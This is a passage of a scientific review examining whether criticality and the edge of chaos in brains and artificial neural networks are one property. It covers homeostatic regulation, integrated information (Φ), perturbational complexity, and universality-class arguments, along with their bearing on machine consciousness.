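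| Input strength | Standard deviation of activity | Factor per step | Disturbance of 0.001 after 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half (0.19) | 0.89 | 1.04 | 0.008 |
| As designed (0.39) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.001 |
| Double (0.78) | 1.28 | 0.90 | 0.000007 |

The spectral radius is 1.47 in every row. Weaker input makes the network chaotic, and stronger input moves it into the ordered phase. Either way, the network stays in that phase as long as the new input lasts, because nothing adjusts the weights.

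Deep networks are less prone to this problem because tanh layers and layer normalization bring the signal to a standard size, though neither reverses a change in the weights.

### Recovery in the visual cortex

Ma, Turrigiano and colleagues (2019), in *Cortical circuit dynamics are homeostatically tuned to criticality in vivo*, recorded spikes in the visual cortex of freely behaving rats for nine days. The activity stayed close to criticality in both light and darkness. Closing one eye severely disrupted criticality, but the activity returned to it over 48 hours.

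The excitatory neurons' dynamics recovered more than 30 hours before homeostatic plasticity adjusted their firing rates, so that adjustment did not cause the recovery. Simulations suggested that changes in inhibitory connections did. Ma and colleagues conclude only that the data are consistent with criticality as a set point, a value to which a system returns after a disturbance.

The measurements concern avalanche criticality, so they do not show that the cortex regulates its distance from chaos. They also rely on the crackling-noise relation between avalanche exponents. In the Washington University in St. Louis article *Brain tunes itself to criticality, maximizing information processing*, co-author Keith Hengen calls this relation the only true signature of criticality so far, but it can also hold without a critical point. If the cortex were in the phase with long-range correlations that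 Sipling and colleagues propose, it could stay there for nine days without regulation, because that phase is stable to perturbations. The departure and return after eye closure are therefore better evidence of regulation than the long stable baseline.

Stronger input can have a similar effect. Shew, Clawson and colleagues, in *Adaptation tunes cortical dynamics to a critical regime during vision*, studied turtle visual cortex using a brain and eye kept connected outside the body. Strong visual stimulation first moved the activity away from criticality, but adaptation quickly brought it back. This resembles the case in the bottom row of the table, except that the activity returned to criticality while the stimulation continued.

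### Drift during waking and return in sleep

Ordinary waking also seems to disturb criticality. Christian Meisel and colleagues reported in 2013 that the power laws in human EEG avalanches deteriorate during sustained wakefulness and that sleep restores them. A follow-up, *Decline of long-range temporal correlations in the human brain during sustained wakefulness* (Meisel, Bailey and colleagues, 2017), found that fluctuations in EEG amplitude lost their long-range correlations over 40 hours without sleep. Correlations shorten on either side of a critical point, so this result does not show in which direction the brain drifts from it.

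The most detailed evidence comes from recordings that Hengen, Ralf Wessel and colleagues made of cortical neurons in eight rats over 10 to 14 days. As WashU's *A unified theory of the mind* recounts, they found in 2024 that waking activity moves the brain away from criticality and sleep restores it. Keeping the rats awake for 90 minutes increased the deviation. The more a rat had slept in the previous two hours, the closer its activity was to criticality during the next hour awake, but its average firing rate was not related to how much it had slept. The deviation was also a better predictor of when the animals would sleep than slow-wave activity, the usual measure of the need for sleep.

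*Inhibitory Decay and Supercritical Brain Dynamics During Sleep Deprivation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the drift is upwards. The researchers scanned 26 people with functional MRI during 36 hours awake. The average branching ratio rose from 0.98 to 1.08. The ratio reached nearly 1.2 in visual and sensorimotor networks after a night without sleep, but hardly changed in the limbic network.

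The starting value is not evidence of criticality, because the researchers chose the threshold for an event so that the first scan would give a ratio near 1. The rise is more informative, but the method averages the ratio of events in successive scans, so more variable activity could look supercritical. If the counts alternated between 10 and 20, for example, the ratios would alternate between 2 and 0.5 and average 1.25, even though activity was not growing. All the scans preceded recovery sleep, so they could not show the ratio returning to its starting value.

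*Emergent functions of noise-driven spontaneous activity* (2025) models a possible mechanism for the return to criticality. In the simulated network, external stimuli disrupt criticality and spontaneous activity restores it, whether the network has become subcritical or supercritical. Sleep could similarly restore criticality in the brain by reducing the influence of external input.

Hengen and Shew (2025), in *Is criticality a unified set-point of brain function?*, make the broadest case for regulation. They argue that brains face selection pressure to compute well in general, and that development, plasticity and homeostasis all converge on criticality because it maximizes many aspects of information processing. From a meta-analysis of 143 datasets published between 2003 and 2024, they attribute a long-standing controversy in the field to a methodological choice unrelated to the underlying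 dynamics.

Consistent signs of criticality across many datasets would not show that the brain regulates criticality, because the signs would be just as consistent if criticality were a by-product of another quantity that the brain regulates. The experiments with eye closure and sleep are more relevant because they track a disturbance and the recovery from it, but they don't identify the quantity that the brain senses.

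### A set point slightly below criticality

The set point may lie a little below the critical point. For *Neuronal Avalanches Differ from Wakefulness to Deep Sleep*, Priesemann, Valderrama and colleagues (2013) recorded from electrodes deep in the human brain. Avalanche sizes closely followed power laws in every state, but avalanches were largest in deep sleep, smaller in waking and smallest in REM sleep. Using a model, they interpreted these differences as small shifts within the subcritical range. Zimmern (2020) reports in *Why Brain Criticality Is Clinically Relevant* that human depth recordings gave a branching ratio below 1 during waking.

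*A scoping review for building a criticality-based conceptual framework of altered states* (2023) also places the healthy waking brain slightly below criticality, and reports that psychedelics move it closer while epilepsy takes it above. The review describes the evidence as scarce and the methods as inconsistent. It places non-REM sleep below criticality, but the large avalanches in the depth recordings suggest that deep sleep is closer to the critical point than waking. Toker and colleagues place the waking cortex slightly on the chaotic side of the edge of chaos, which is compatible with these results because a network can be below one transition and above the other.

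Firing-rate homeostasis could produce such a margin. In a model that Wilting and Priesemann (2018) developed with Johannes Zierenberg, neurons adjust their connections to keep their firing rate constant. Let $r$ be the average number of spikes per time step, $h$ the number that external input causes directly, and $m$ the branching ratio. In a steady state $r = mr + h$, so

$$m = 1 - \frac{h}{r}.$$

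The branching ratio settles at 0.99 if external input causes 1% of the spikes, and at 0.9 if it causes 10%. With almost no input, the ratio approaches 1 and the network bursts. This would explain why isolated networks in a dish burst while the living cortex is continuously active, even though their neurons and plasticity are presumably similar.

The model also shows how a network could approach criticality without sensing it, since the neurons respond only to their firing rates. But the model cannot explain a recovery of criticality that came 30 hours before firing rates adjusted, so the visual cortex probably regulates something besides firing rates.

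### Artificial networks that adjust themselves

Some artificial networks have rules that change their distance from the boundary as they run. Bertschinger and colleagues proposed one in 2004 for networks of on-off units with $K$ inputs each. Like the binary reservoirs described earlier, these networks are at the edge of chaos when flipping one input flips a unit's output with probability $1/K$. Each unit estimates this probability by counting the inputs that would each carry its total across the threshold if flipped. At the edge, this count averages one. If the average is higher, the unit shrinks all its incoming weights slightly, and if it is lower, the unit enlarges them. The external input keeps its strength, so smaller weights give it more control over the unit.

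Networks of 500 units that started in either the chaotic or the ordered phase approached the edge of chaos within several hundred steps. Their performance on the three-bit parity task rose to that of networks that had critical weights from the start, and stayed there. The tests did not include a change of input partway through, but the rule should compensate for one too, because the estimate includes the effect of the input.

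Biological neurons also scale their incoming connections together. According to *Excitatory-Inhibitory Homeostasis and Diaschisis*, this synaptic scaling keeps the firing rates of pyramidal neurons stable and takes hours to days in rodents. The artificial rule responds to the unit's sensitivity instead of its firing rate.

Phase Transition Adaptation, the method of Gallicchio and colleagues, senses a Lyapunov exponent. Its reservoir is a ring in which each unit receives input from its neighbour. Because of this simple structure, all the local exponents at a given step are equal to

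$$\lambda = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \ln\big[a_k\,(1-x_k^2)\big],$$

where $a_k$ is the gain of unit $k$, $x_k$ its activity, and $1-x_k^2$ the slope of its tanh curve. The method changes every unit's gain and bias to bring $\lambda$ closer to zero, and stops at about −0.1 to avoid numerical problems. Disturbances then shrink by about 10% per step. Although Gallicchio and colleagues describe the rule as local, each unit needs to know $\lambda$, an average over the whole ring.

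With weak input, the adapted ring of 100 units reached a memory capacity of 95, compared with 93 for a ring whose settings came from a random search and 43 for an ordinary reservoir, so most of the advantage over the ordinary reservoir came from the ring structure. With input 100 times stronger, the capacities were 41, 20 and 16, so adaptation mattered more. The experiments trained the readout after adaptation had stopped, so the method automated the designer's choice of settings but did not regulate the network in use.

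Early versions of the method that could also adjust input strength consistently reduced it to zero. Removing the input keeps units on the steep part of their response curves, which raises a negative exponent. A rule that optimizes only for closeness to the edge can therefore cut a network off from the signals it is supposed to process.

Fabian Schubert and Claudius Gros developed a rule in 2021 that keeps working while the reservoir processes input. Each unit multiplies its previous output by the desired spectral radius and compares the square of the result with the square of the input it receives from other units. If the input from other units is too large, the unit lowers its gain. When activity in different units is only weakly correlated, the network settles at the desired radius. But a network with the desired radius can still be on the wrong side of the boundary, as the table shows.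 The rule corrects a disturbance of the weights but not the effect of a change in input.

Benjamin Cramer and colleagues (2020) used input strength to set how close a spiking network was to avalanche criticality. The network ran on neuromorphic hardware, whose electronic circuits imitate neurons, and its plasticity changed the connections in response to the neurons' activity. Weak input led to stronger recurrent connections and a state close to criticality, while strong input kept the network further below it. Being close to criticality improved performance on complex tasks but worsened it on simple ones, so one fixed set point would not suit every task.

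### Whether origin or robustness matters

Two networks can have the same weights, input and activity even if only one has a rule that would restore its weights after a disturbance. While that network is at its set point, the rule leaves the weights unchanged, so the activity of both networks has the same Lyapunov exponents, correlations and avalanches. No recording of their undisturbed activity could therefore distinguish them.

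The regulated and unregulated networks do differ if the weights count as part of the state. Weakening all of a unit's incoming connections has a lasting effect in the unregulated network, so the exponent in that direction is zero. In the regulated network the connections recover, so the exponent is negative. This is a present physical difference between the networks and does not depend on their histories. If an engineer places one regulated network at its set point and an identical one gets there by itself, they will behave the same afterward. The argument from origin therefore fails, and only its point about robustness could matter.

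Slow regulation matters little for the claim about consciousness. Proponents tie consciousness to the brain's current distance from a critical point, which anaesthetics can change within minutes, while recovery from eye closure took two days. If something blocked the slow mechanisms for an hour without otherwise affecting the brain, its activity would hardly change, so the claim would imply that the person stayed conscious.

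Fast adaptation like that in the turtle cortex is different because it shapes activity from one stimulus to the next. A network with it and an otherwise identical network without it could have the same dynamics only while the input stayed statistically steady. They would diverge as soon as the input changed strength, and natural input changes constantly.

If a brain returns to the same distance from the edge of chaos after disturbances in both directions, that distance, or something closely tied to it, probably has a function. An artificial network with fixed weights near the edge provides no such evidence, because its position may reflect only the designer's choice. Most artificial networks lack regulation, but engineers can add it, as the 2004 rule shows. To test whether a network regulates its distance from the edge, one would change the strength of its input, keep the input at the new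 level, and measure whether the driven exponent returns to its earlier value.

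## Integrated information and complexity at critical points

A critical point might matter for consciousness because experience seems to be both unified and varied. *The brain* (2008) compares a system at a phase transition to a brain that has to keep its regions distinct while combining their activity. It concludes that the brain needs a phase transition to be conscious.

A measure that is high only when a system has both unity and variety will be low if all the parts are frozen or move in step, because the system then has few possible states and observing it conveys little information. It will also be low if the parts are independent, because no part carries information about any other, even though the system has many states. The measure must therefore peak somewhere between these extremes, but whether it peaks at a critical point depends on the system and the measure.

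### Integrated information

Integrated information theory (IIT), which Giulio Tononi introduced, equates consciousness with such a measure. Mediano, Rosas and colleagues (2021), in *Integrated Information as a Common Signature of Dynamical and Information-Processing Complexity*, set out a version from 2008 that works on ordinary recordings. It uses mutual information, $I$, the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. One divides a system $X$ into two parts, $M^1$ and $M^2$, and calculates

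$$\varphi = I(X_{t-\tau};X_t) - \sum_{k=1}^{2} I(M^k_{t-\tau};M^k_t),$$

where $\tau$ is a chosen time lag. This is how much better the whole system predicts its own future than its two parts do separately. The integrated information, Φ, is the value of $\varphi$ for the division that loses the least, after a correction for parts of unequal size.

Suppose two units each hold a random value of 0 or 1 and swap values at every step. The pair's present state determines its next state, so it provides 2 bits of information about that state. Neither unit's present value predicts its own next value, so Φ is 2 bits. If each unit keeps its value instead, the units separately account for 1 bit each, and Φ is zero.

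A pair of noisy units illustrates the peak between order and disorder. If the two units agree, each independently keeps their shared value at the next step with probability $q$. If they differ, each takes a random value. The table gives the long-run results in bits.

| Probability $q$ | Whole system | Each unit alone | Φ | Corrected Φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (random) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
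| 0.85 | 0.44 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.37 | 0.00 | 0.37 |
| 1 (frozen) | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

Φ becomes negative because the formula subtracts information twice when both units carry it. Mediano and colleagues correct this by measuring how much information each unit's present carries about each unit's future and adding back the smallest of these amounts. The correction moves the peak from about $q = 0.85$ to about 0.94.

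Both versions of Φ peak between order and disorder in a system of two units, which cannot have a phase transition, so a peak in Φ is not evidence of a critical point.

### The full Φ of the theory

The theory's own Φ is much harder to calculate. Aguilera (2019), in *Scaling Behaviour and Critical Phase Transitions in Integrated Information Theory*, describes the 2014 version, IIT 3.0, which works roughly as follows:

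1. List the probability of every transition from every possible state of the system, including states that it never enters by itself.
2. For each group of units, work out how strongly its present state constrains the system's previous and next states.
3. Cut the group in two by replacing the signals across the cut with random noise. The change from the least damaging cut is that group's integrated information.
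4. Cut the connections from one part of the whole system to the rest, in one direction only, and repeat the calculation. Φ is the difference that the least damaging of these cuts makes to the results for all the groups.

Computing the full Φ is feasible only for networks of up to about a dozen binary units, so studies of larger systems use substitutes such as the 2008 formula. These substitutes measure how well a system's observed activity predicts its future, whereas the full Φ measures how its parts would affect one another if they were set to any possible state. Aguilera notes that competing definitions of Φ sometimes give radically different results even in small systems.

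### Where Φ peaks in models

In *The Emergence of Integrated Information, Complexity, and ‘Consciousness’ at Criticality* (2020), Popiel, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues calculated the full Φ for 159 networks of five units. They used the Ising model, a model of magnets in which each unit is either +1 or −1 and tends to align with the units connected to it. All connections were positive, with random strengths. The units align at low temperatures and flip at random at high temperatures.

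Average Φ, like the magnetization, was high in the ordered phase and fell as the temperature rose, so it did not peak at the critical temperature, but its fluctuations over time did. Popiel and colleagues emphasize that Φ is both large and variable only near this temperature, but the theory equates consciousness with the amount of Φ, not its variability. Φ is probably high in the ordered phase because the calculation of the full Φ includes states that an aligned network never visits. In networks this small, the critical temperature is just the temperature at which the magnetization fluctuates most.

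Substitutes for Φ tend to peak near transitions. In *Integrated Information and Metastability in Systems of Coupled Oscillators*, Mediano, Farah and Shanahan (2016) simulated eight communities of 32 oscillators that pulled one another into step. As they varied a delay in this pull, the communities synchronized, stayed out of step or drifted in and out of synchrony. To calculate Φ, they recorded only whether each community was highly synchronized at each moment. Φ was high only in a narrow band within the transition between synchronized and unsynchronized behavior. Shuffling the order of the recorded moments reduced Φ to zero but did not affect two other measures of complexity, so Φ reflects patterns in time that those measures do not capture.

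Φ was also very sensitive to measurement error. Randomly flipping 5% of the recorded values reduced Φ by 70%. A difference in Φ between two brain recordings could therefore come from a difference in noise.

In their 2021 study, Mediano and colleagues also tested the edge of chaos directly by repeating Langton's experiment on cellular automata, using cells that could take six values. As they gradually filled in a rule table, the corrected Φ was highest around the transition to chaos. The transition came at different points in different automata, but their Φ curves lined up when plotted relative to it. Φ stayed above zero in the chaotic phase because the rules are deterministic, so a whole row of cells predicts its middle section better than its two halves can separately. In the simplest two-valued automata, Φ was only slightly lower for chaotic rules than for the complex ones that Langton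 associated with computation. Within individual automata, Φ was high in stationary patterns, which store information, and in moving ones, which transfer it. This fits the peaks in storage and transfer that Boedecker and colleagues found in reservoirs.

Two studies used models of the whole brain. In *The signatures of conscious access and phenomenology* (2017), activity spreads between brain regions when it exceeds a threshold. Φ, Lempel-Ziv complexity and the information that regions share were all highest close to the critical threshold. Kim and Lee (2019), in *Criticality as a Determinant of Integrated Information Φ in Human Brain Networks*, modelled 78 cortical regions as oscillators at about 10 Hz, connected according to brain scans of 80 adults. As they strengthened the connections, Φ peaked at about the same connection strength as fluctuations in synchrony did, their measure of criticality.

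| Model | Measure | Transition | Where the measure is highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five Ising units (Popiel and colleagues) | full Φ | random to aligned | ordered phase; only its fluctuations peak at the transition |
| 256 oscillators (Mediano and colleagues, 2016) | 2008 formula | unsynchronized to synchronized | narrow band within the transition |
| Six-valued automata (Mediano and colleagues, 2021) | corrected 2008 formula | order to chaos | around the transition |
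| Brain regions with a threshold (*The signatures of conscious access and phenomenology*) | a form of Φ | activity that dies out to activity that sustains itself | close to the transition |
| 78 brain regions as oscillators (Kim and Lee) | average over small groups | unsynchronized to synchronized | close to the transition |

These models have four different transitions, and only the automata show a peak at the edge of chaos. The results therefore support a link between Φ and transitions in general more than they support a special role for the edge of chaos.

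Kim and Lee also analysed EEG from seven volunteers who inhaled increasing and then decreasing amounts of the anaesthetic sevoflurane. Both Φ and the fluctuations in synchrony were highest while the volunteers responded to commands, and fell as they stopped responding. But the analysis used only activity between 8 and 12 Hz, and both measures depend on how the signals from different channels vary together. A change in this one rhythm could therefore lower both measures without changing the brain's distance from a critical point. Kim and Lee acknowledge that the sample was small and that unresponsive people may still be conscious.

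### Φ in very large networks

True critical points exist only in infinitely large systems. *Integrated information in the thermodynamic limit* (Aguilera and Di Paolo, 2018) therefore calculates a simplified $\varphi$ for an infinite Ising network in which every connection has the same strength. If $J$ is the total strength of a unit's connections and $m$ is the average activity, the network settles where $m = \tanh(Jm)$. The average is zero when $J$ is below 1, and most units align when $J$ is above 1.

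In this network, the least damaging cut isolates a single unit. With $N$ units, this is like reducing $J$ by a fraction $1/N$. Each unit's average then changes by an amount proportional to $1/N$, and adding the changes over all $N$ units gives

$$\varphi = \frac{J}{2}\,\frac{dm}{dJ}.$$

$\varphi$ measures how sensitive the network's activity is to its connection strength. It is about 0.28 at $J = 1.5$, 1.2 at $J = 1.1$ and 4.3 at $J = 1.01$, and it grows without bound as $J$ approaches 1 from above. Below $J = 1$ it is zero because the units are independent. In finite networks it rises as $J$ approaches the critical point from either side.

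This is a clear mathematical link between integrated information and a critical point, but that point is not an edge of chaos because, as in the contact process, neither phase is chaotic. A small disturbance to $m$ shrinks on both sides of the transition. Each step multiplies it by 0.9 at $J = 0.9$ and by about 0.82 at $J = 1.1$.

Aguilera and Di Paolo had to change some of the theory's rules to obtain this result. In the 2019 study, Aguilera tested such changes one by one in finite networks:

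- **The starting assumption about the past.** To infer what caused the present state, IIT 3.0 treats all previous states as equally likely. Φ then stays high far into the ordered phase, and the peak at the critical point disappears. Weighting past states by how often the network visits them restores it.
- **Units outside the group.** IIT 3.0 replaces some of these units with random noise and fixes others in their present state. When Aguilera measured three quarters of a network, noise moved the peak to stronger connections. In an infinite network it would move from $J = 1$ to about 1.33, because only three quarters of each unit's input would still be coordinated. Fixing the outside units produced a lower peak in the ordered phase. The peak stayed at the critical point only when the outside units behaved normally.
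- **The timing of the noise.** If one measures effects over several steps but adds noise across the cut only at the first, $\varphi$ is close to zero at the critical point. Adding noise at every step produces a peak there.
- **The measure of distance.** The distance that IIT 3.0 uses makes $\varphi$ grow with network size near the critical point. With another common measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the peak shrinks as the network grows.

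Aguilera regards a failure to detect the critical point as a defect of IIT 3.0. A defender of the theory could reply that Φ measures causal power and need not follow the dynamics. Either way, if researchers choose a version of Φ because it peaks at critical points, the peak is no longer independent evidence that critical systems are more conscious.

### Perturbational and Lempel-Ziv complexity

Because nobody can calculate the full Φ of a brain, clinical researchers use simpler measures of complexity. To compute one of these, Lempel-Ziv complexity, they first convert a signal into 0s and 1s, for example according to whether each value is above average. An algorithm then reads the sequence from left to right and marks off a new segment whenever it meets a pattern that has not occurred before. More segments mean higher complexity. The sequence 0101010101010101 has three segments: 0, 1 and the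 remainder, which only repeats what came before. The sequence 0001101001000101 is equally long but has six: 0, 001, 10, 100, 1000 and 101.

This measure increases with variety but does not capture unity, and random noise scores highest. The perturbational complexity index (PCI), which Casali and colleagues introduced in 2013, addresses this by applying the algorithm to the brain's response to a stimulus. A magnetic pulse activates one patch of cortex through the skull while EEG records the effect. The analysis marks where and when activity rises significantly above its usual level and calculates the Lempel-Ziv complexity of the resulting pattern. The pattern is simple if the response stays local and repetitive if the whole cortex responds in the same way, so a high score requires activity that spreads widely and differs from place to place. Ordinary background noise adds little to the score.

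The complexity of both spontaneous brain activity and the brain's responses to stimulation falls under some anaesthetics. Schartner, Seth and colleagues (2015) found that people's spontaneous EEG became less complex under propofol (*Complexity of Multi-Dimensional Spontaneous EEG Decreases during Propofol Induced General Anaesthesia*). Arena, Comolatti and colleagues (2021) stimulated the cortex of rats directly and found that responses were highly complex during waking but far simpler under propofol and sevoflurane (*General Anesthesia Disrupts Complex Cortical Dynamics in Response to Intracranial Electrical Stimulation*).

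Near a critical point, a system responds strongly and recovers slowly, so a pulse has more opportunity to spread and produce varied activity. *Spatiotemporal brain complexity quantifies consciousness outside of perturbation paradigms* supports a connection between spontaneous and evoked complexity. In its large-scale brain model, similar dynamics produced both complex responses to stimulation and constantly changing spontaneous activity.

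The most direct evidence from recordings comes from Maschke, O'Byrne and colleagues (2024), in *Critical dynamics in spontaneous EEG predict anesthetic-induced loss of consciousness*. In healthy adults under propofol, xenon or ketamine, they predicted individual PCI values with high accuracy from dynamical properties of the resting EEG alone. They conclude that perturbational complexity is firmly linked to criticality and that criticality is necessary for consciousness.

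The first conclusion is plausible, but the second is too strong, because a correlation does not show that losing criticality causes the loss of complexity or of consciousness. Slow waves under anaesthesia, for example, could both simplify the response to a pulse and change the statistics of the resting EEG. Responses can also become simpler on either side of a critical point, so a low PCI cannot resolve the disagreement over whether anaesthesia makes the cortex more stable or more chaotic.

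### Feedforward networks and digital computers

The one-way cuts explain why IIT excludes strictly feedforward networks. These networks have no connections from later layers to earlier ones, so a cut in that direction changes nothing and Φ is zero. A feedforward image classifier therefore has a Φ of zero even if its initial weights put it exactly at the edge of chaos.

The practical substitutes can give a different result. Suppose one unit is randomly set to 0 or 1 with equal probability at every step, and a second unit copies it one step later. The pair's current state carries 1 bit of information about its next state, but neither unit's state carries any information about its own next state, so the 2008 formula gives a Φ of 1 bit for a feedforward system. A positive value from a substitute therefore does not mean that a network is conscious according to the theory.

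Recurrent networks can have a positive Φ, but they normally run as programs on digital computers, and integrated information theory applies to the hardware. Albantakis and Tononi argue in *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) that a computer would probably break up into many small parts with little integration, whatever software it runs. They regard the simulated network as virtual, with no causal structure of its own.

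In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024) applied IIT to small systems of on-off units, including a basic stored-program computer that perfectly simulated another of the systems. Under IIT, the two were not equivalent in experience even though they performed the same function, and this held whatever function the computer simulated. Findlay and colleagues conclude that, if the theory is right, a digital computer could reproduce human behaviour, possibly by simulating every neuron, without reproducing human experience.

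On this theory, a simulated network gains no integrated information from being critical. If an engineer changes the gain in a simulation from 0.5 to 1, the simulated activity moves to the edge of chaos, but the processor's circuits stay the same. Criticality could matter if the network were built physically. Albantakis and Tononi accept that a silicon brain with a causal structure like that of a natural brain would be conscious. For this reason, the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Consciousness and AI* treats IIT as an alternative both to functionalism and to the view that consciousness requires life.

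*A Traditional Scientific Perspective on the Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness*, by contrast, takes the theory to exclude only strictly feedforward designs and counts existing recurrent computer networks as candidates. This reading does not distinguish a network from the machine that simulates it. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) reports that the philosopher David Chalmers has asked for an explanation of why, according to IIT, conventional computers could not be conscious. The small systems of Findlay and colleagues provide part of that explanation, although no one can calculate the full Φ of a real processor.

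### The functionalist reply

Computational functionalists hold that performing the right computations is both necessary and sufficient for consciousness. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) explains that, on this view, consciousness depends on the abstract causal organization of the processing, which can be the same in neurons, a chip or a virtual machine running on other software.

Shanahan (2015), in *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, criticizes IIT's rejection of functionalism with a thought experiment in which surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with digital devices that respond to signals exactly as the neurons did. As with the implant in the unfolding argument, the person's behaviour and reports never change. If the finished system has a very low Φ, the theory implies that experience faded or vanished along the way while the person sincerely denied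 noticing anything. Functionalists find this hard to believe and conclude that the experience would have continued.

Supporters of IIT can accept that the reports would be wrong, since they already hold that a system's behaviour need not match its experience, but then no report could count as evidence for the theory. They can also say that Φ could survive the replacement if the devices preserve the brain's physical pattern of causes and effects, but probably not if a central processor takes over the neurons' work. Shanahan suggests that functionalism and IIT both have something to offer a science of consciousness, and does not use the thought experiment to establish functionalism or to reject IIT outright.

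If functionalism is right, being simulated does not count against a network's being conscious. A simulation that reproduces a brain's activity step by step also reproduces its response to disturbances, and therefore its Lyapunov exponents. If closeness to chaos is part of the organization that consciousness requires, it would then matter as much in the simulation as in the brain.

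## Arguments for and against treating the two as one property

Existing artificial networks are not simulations of brains, so the claim that they share the brain's criticality needs an argument of its own.

### Universality

Ghavasieh, Vila-Miñana and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Physics of Deep Learning and Brains*, conclude that biological and artificial networks have universal features in common. The argument runs:

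1. Systems near a continuous phase transition fall into universality classes, and all members of a class have the same critical exponents, whatever they are made of.
2. Brains and deep networks belong to the same class.
3. Their large-scale behaviour near the transition is therefore the same, and the difference between neurons and silicon is irrelevant to it.

Universality classes are well-established physics. Whether brains and deep networks share one depends on measured exponents.

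Ghavasieh and colleagues tracked signal strength through random tanh networks of 3,000 layers without biases. They defined an avalanche as a run of layers in which the signal stays stronger than it was at the input, and the avalanche's size as the excess strength summed over those layers. From about four million avalanches, they estimated exponents of 1.34 for size and 1.53 for duration in wide networks. Average size grew as the 1.53 power of duration, close to the 1.58 that the crackling-noise relation predicts. They chose the weight variances that made the distributions look most like power laws, so the agreement between the exponents is better evidence than the power laws.

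These exponents match the values of 1.33 and 1.50 for Barkhausen noise, the crackling of a magnet whose magnetization changes in small jumps. They differ from those published for the cortex, where size exponents range from 1.5 to about 2.6.

An ordinary random walk gives almost the same exponents. The probability that a walk first returns to its starting level after $D$ steps falls as $D^{-3/2}$. Its typical height grows as $\sqrt{D}$, so the area under it grows as $D^{3/2}$, and the crackling-noise relation gives a size exponent of $4/3$. In layers of finite width, a signal's strength fluctuates at random and can follow such a walk. *Tuning Universality in Deep Neural Networks* (Ghavasieh, 2025) derives the avalanches of deep networks from random walks and shows that changing the activation function can move a network into another universality class. Artificial networks therefore have no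 single set of exponents that brains could share.

The ResNet, a common residual architecture, is the best candidate for a match with the brain. Ghavasieh and colleagues report that three ResNet variants are consistent with mean-field directed percolation. The simple branching process belongs to the same universality class, and Beggs and Plenz found its size exponent of 3/2 in cortical tissue. However, *A devil's advocate view on 'self-organized' brain criticality* (2021) argues that the brain should have mean-field exponents simply because its neurons are so densely connected. If so, exponents shared by ResNets and the brain would show little beyond dense connectivity. The brain's universality class is also unsettled. *Phase transitions in in vivo or in vitro populations of spiking neurons* (2023) uses high-resolution recordings to suggest that neural avalanches do not belong to the directed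 percolation class, and it assigns neurons in living brains and neurons in a dish to different classes.

To support treating the two as one property, matching exponents would also have to describe the same quantity. In a tanh network with a bias variance of 0.05, the difference between two inputs has a critical point at a weight variance of 1.76, but Tamai and colleagues note that the signal's strength has no transition there. Without biases, the strength also has a transition, at a weight variance of 1. The difference between inputs and the squared strength both grow in proportion to the distance from their critical points, so one exponent describes two different quantities in the same kind of network.

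Ghavasieh and colleagues found that learning depended more on how sensitive the signal's strength was to the weights than on closeness to the edge of chaos. In networks with biases, this sensitivity is greatest away from the edge. They report that networks train poorly along most of the edge, which is hard to reconcile with Schoenholz and colleagues' finding that networks with a bias variance of 0.05 trained well near it.

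### Shared mathematics

Bruce Stephenson and Robin Macomber make a historical case in *Convergent Discovery of Critical Phenomena Mathematics Across Disciplines*:

1. Researchers in machine learning, neuroscience and other fields developed measures of closeness to a critical point largely without knowing of one another's work.
2. Such convergence is likely if the problem itself dictates the mathematics.
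3. The measures therefore correspond, in the sense that they classify the same states of a system as critical.

The independence of the discoveries is doubtful in the two fields relevant here. Stephenson and Macomber themselves call both discoveries only "qualified independent", because the edge-of-chaos idea was already circulating in neural computation and Beggs and Plenz cited earlier work on self-organized criticality. They trace the machine-learning discovery to Jaeger's 2001 report on echo state networks. But Bertschinger and colleagues took the edge of chaos from research on complex systems, and Poole and colleagues adapted their mean-field theory from physics. Under the preprint's definitions, both borrowings count as transfers between fields.

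Its citation analysis covers 28,591 papers that cite 15 founding works. Between 56% and 69% of the citations crossed fields, compared with 76% to 84% expected if researchers cited all fields at random. Specialists naturally cite their own field more, so this gap is weak evidence that they didn't know about work in the other fields.

Even independent discovery would not show that the two are one property. The only exact equivalence Stephenson and Macomber prove is between two measures of long-range correlation, for one family of random processes. They acknowledge that the spectral radius is a different kind of quantity, which gives a condition for local stability. Measures can also give conflicting results for the same system. The spiking network of Kanders and Stoop passed the tests for avalanche criticality even though its Lyapunov exponent was far above zero.

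### Shared benefits

A more practical argument for treating the two as one property is based on memory and sensitivity. Reservoirs often remember and separate inputs best near the edge of chaos, and models of the brain respond to the widest range of stimuli and transmit the most information near a critical point. If the same benefits appear in both, the same property may produce them. Toker and colleagues rely on this connection when they cite deep networks to support their account of the cortex.

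A shared effect is weak evidence of a shared cause. State-space layers have long memories without any transition to chaos, and the contact process becomes extremely sensitive at a critical point although neither side of that point is chaotic.

The benefits also arise at different stages. In deep networks, criticality mainly helps signals and gradients survive at the start of training, whereas the claim about consciousness concerns brains that have already learned. Ghavasieh and colleagues do not generally expect trained networks to remain near criticality, because tasks impose their own scales. Even for learning, Tamai and colleagues found that tuning a deep network to the boundary was necessary but not sufficient for the best performance on new data.

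### Reasons to keep them apart

The most general objection is that "criticality" covers several transitions, so two systems can both be critical without sharing a property. Some proponents of the claim that the brain is critical accept that the term covers several transitions. *From structure to experience* lists avalanches, edge-of-chaos dynamics and pattern formation as separate forms of criticality that may occur together or alternate. It adds that the brain may be in a Griffiths phase, an extended region of near-critical behaviour that requires no precise tuning. Calling both systems critical therefore doesn't show that they share a property, but a particular network and a particular brain could still be near the same transition.

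Another objection is that exponents can describe different things. An exponent may refer to activity over time, to signals across layers, or to a model fitted to a recording. The distinction between time and layers separates only feedforward networks from brains, since recurrent networks also have activity over time. The gap between a fitted model and the brain itself is a measurement problem that better methods could narrow.

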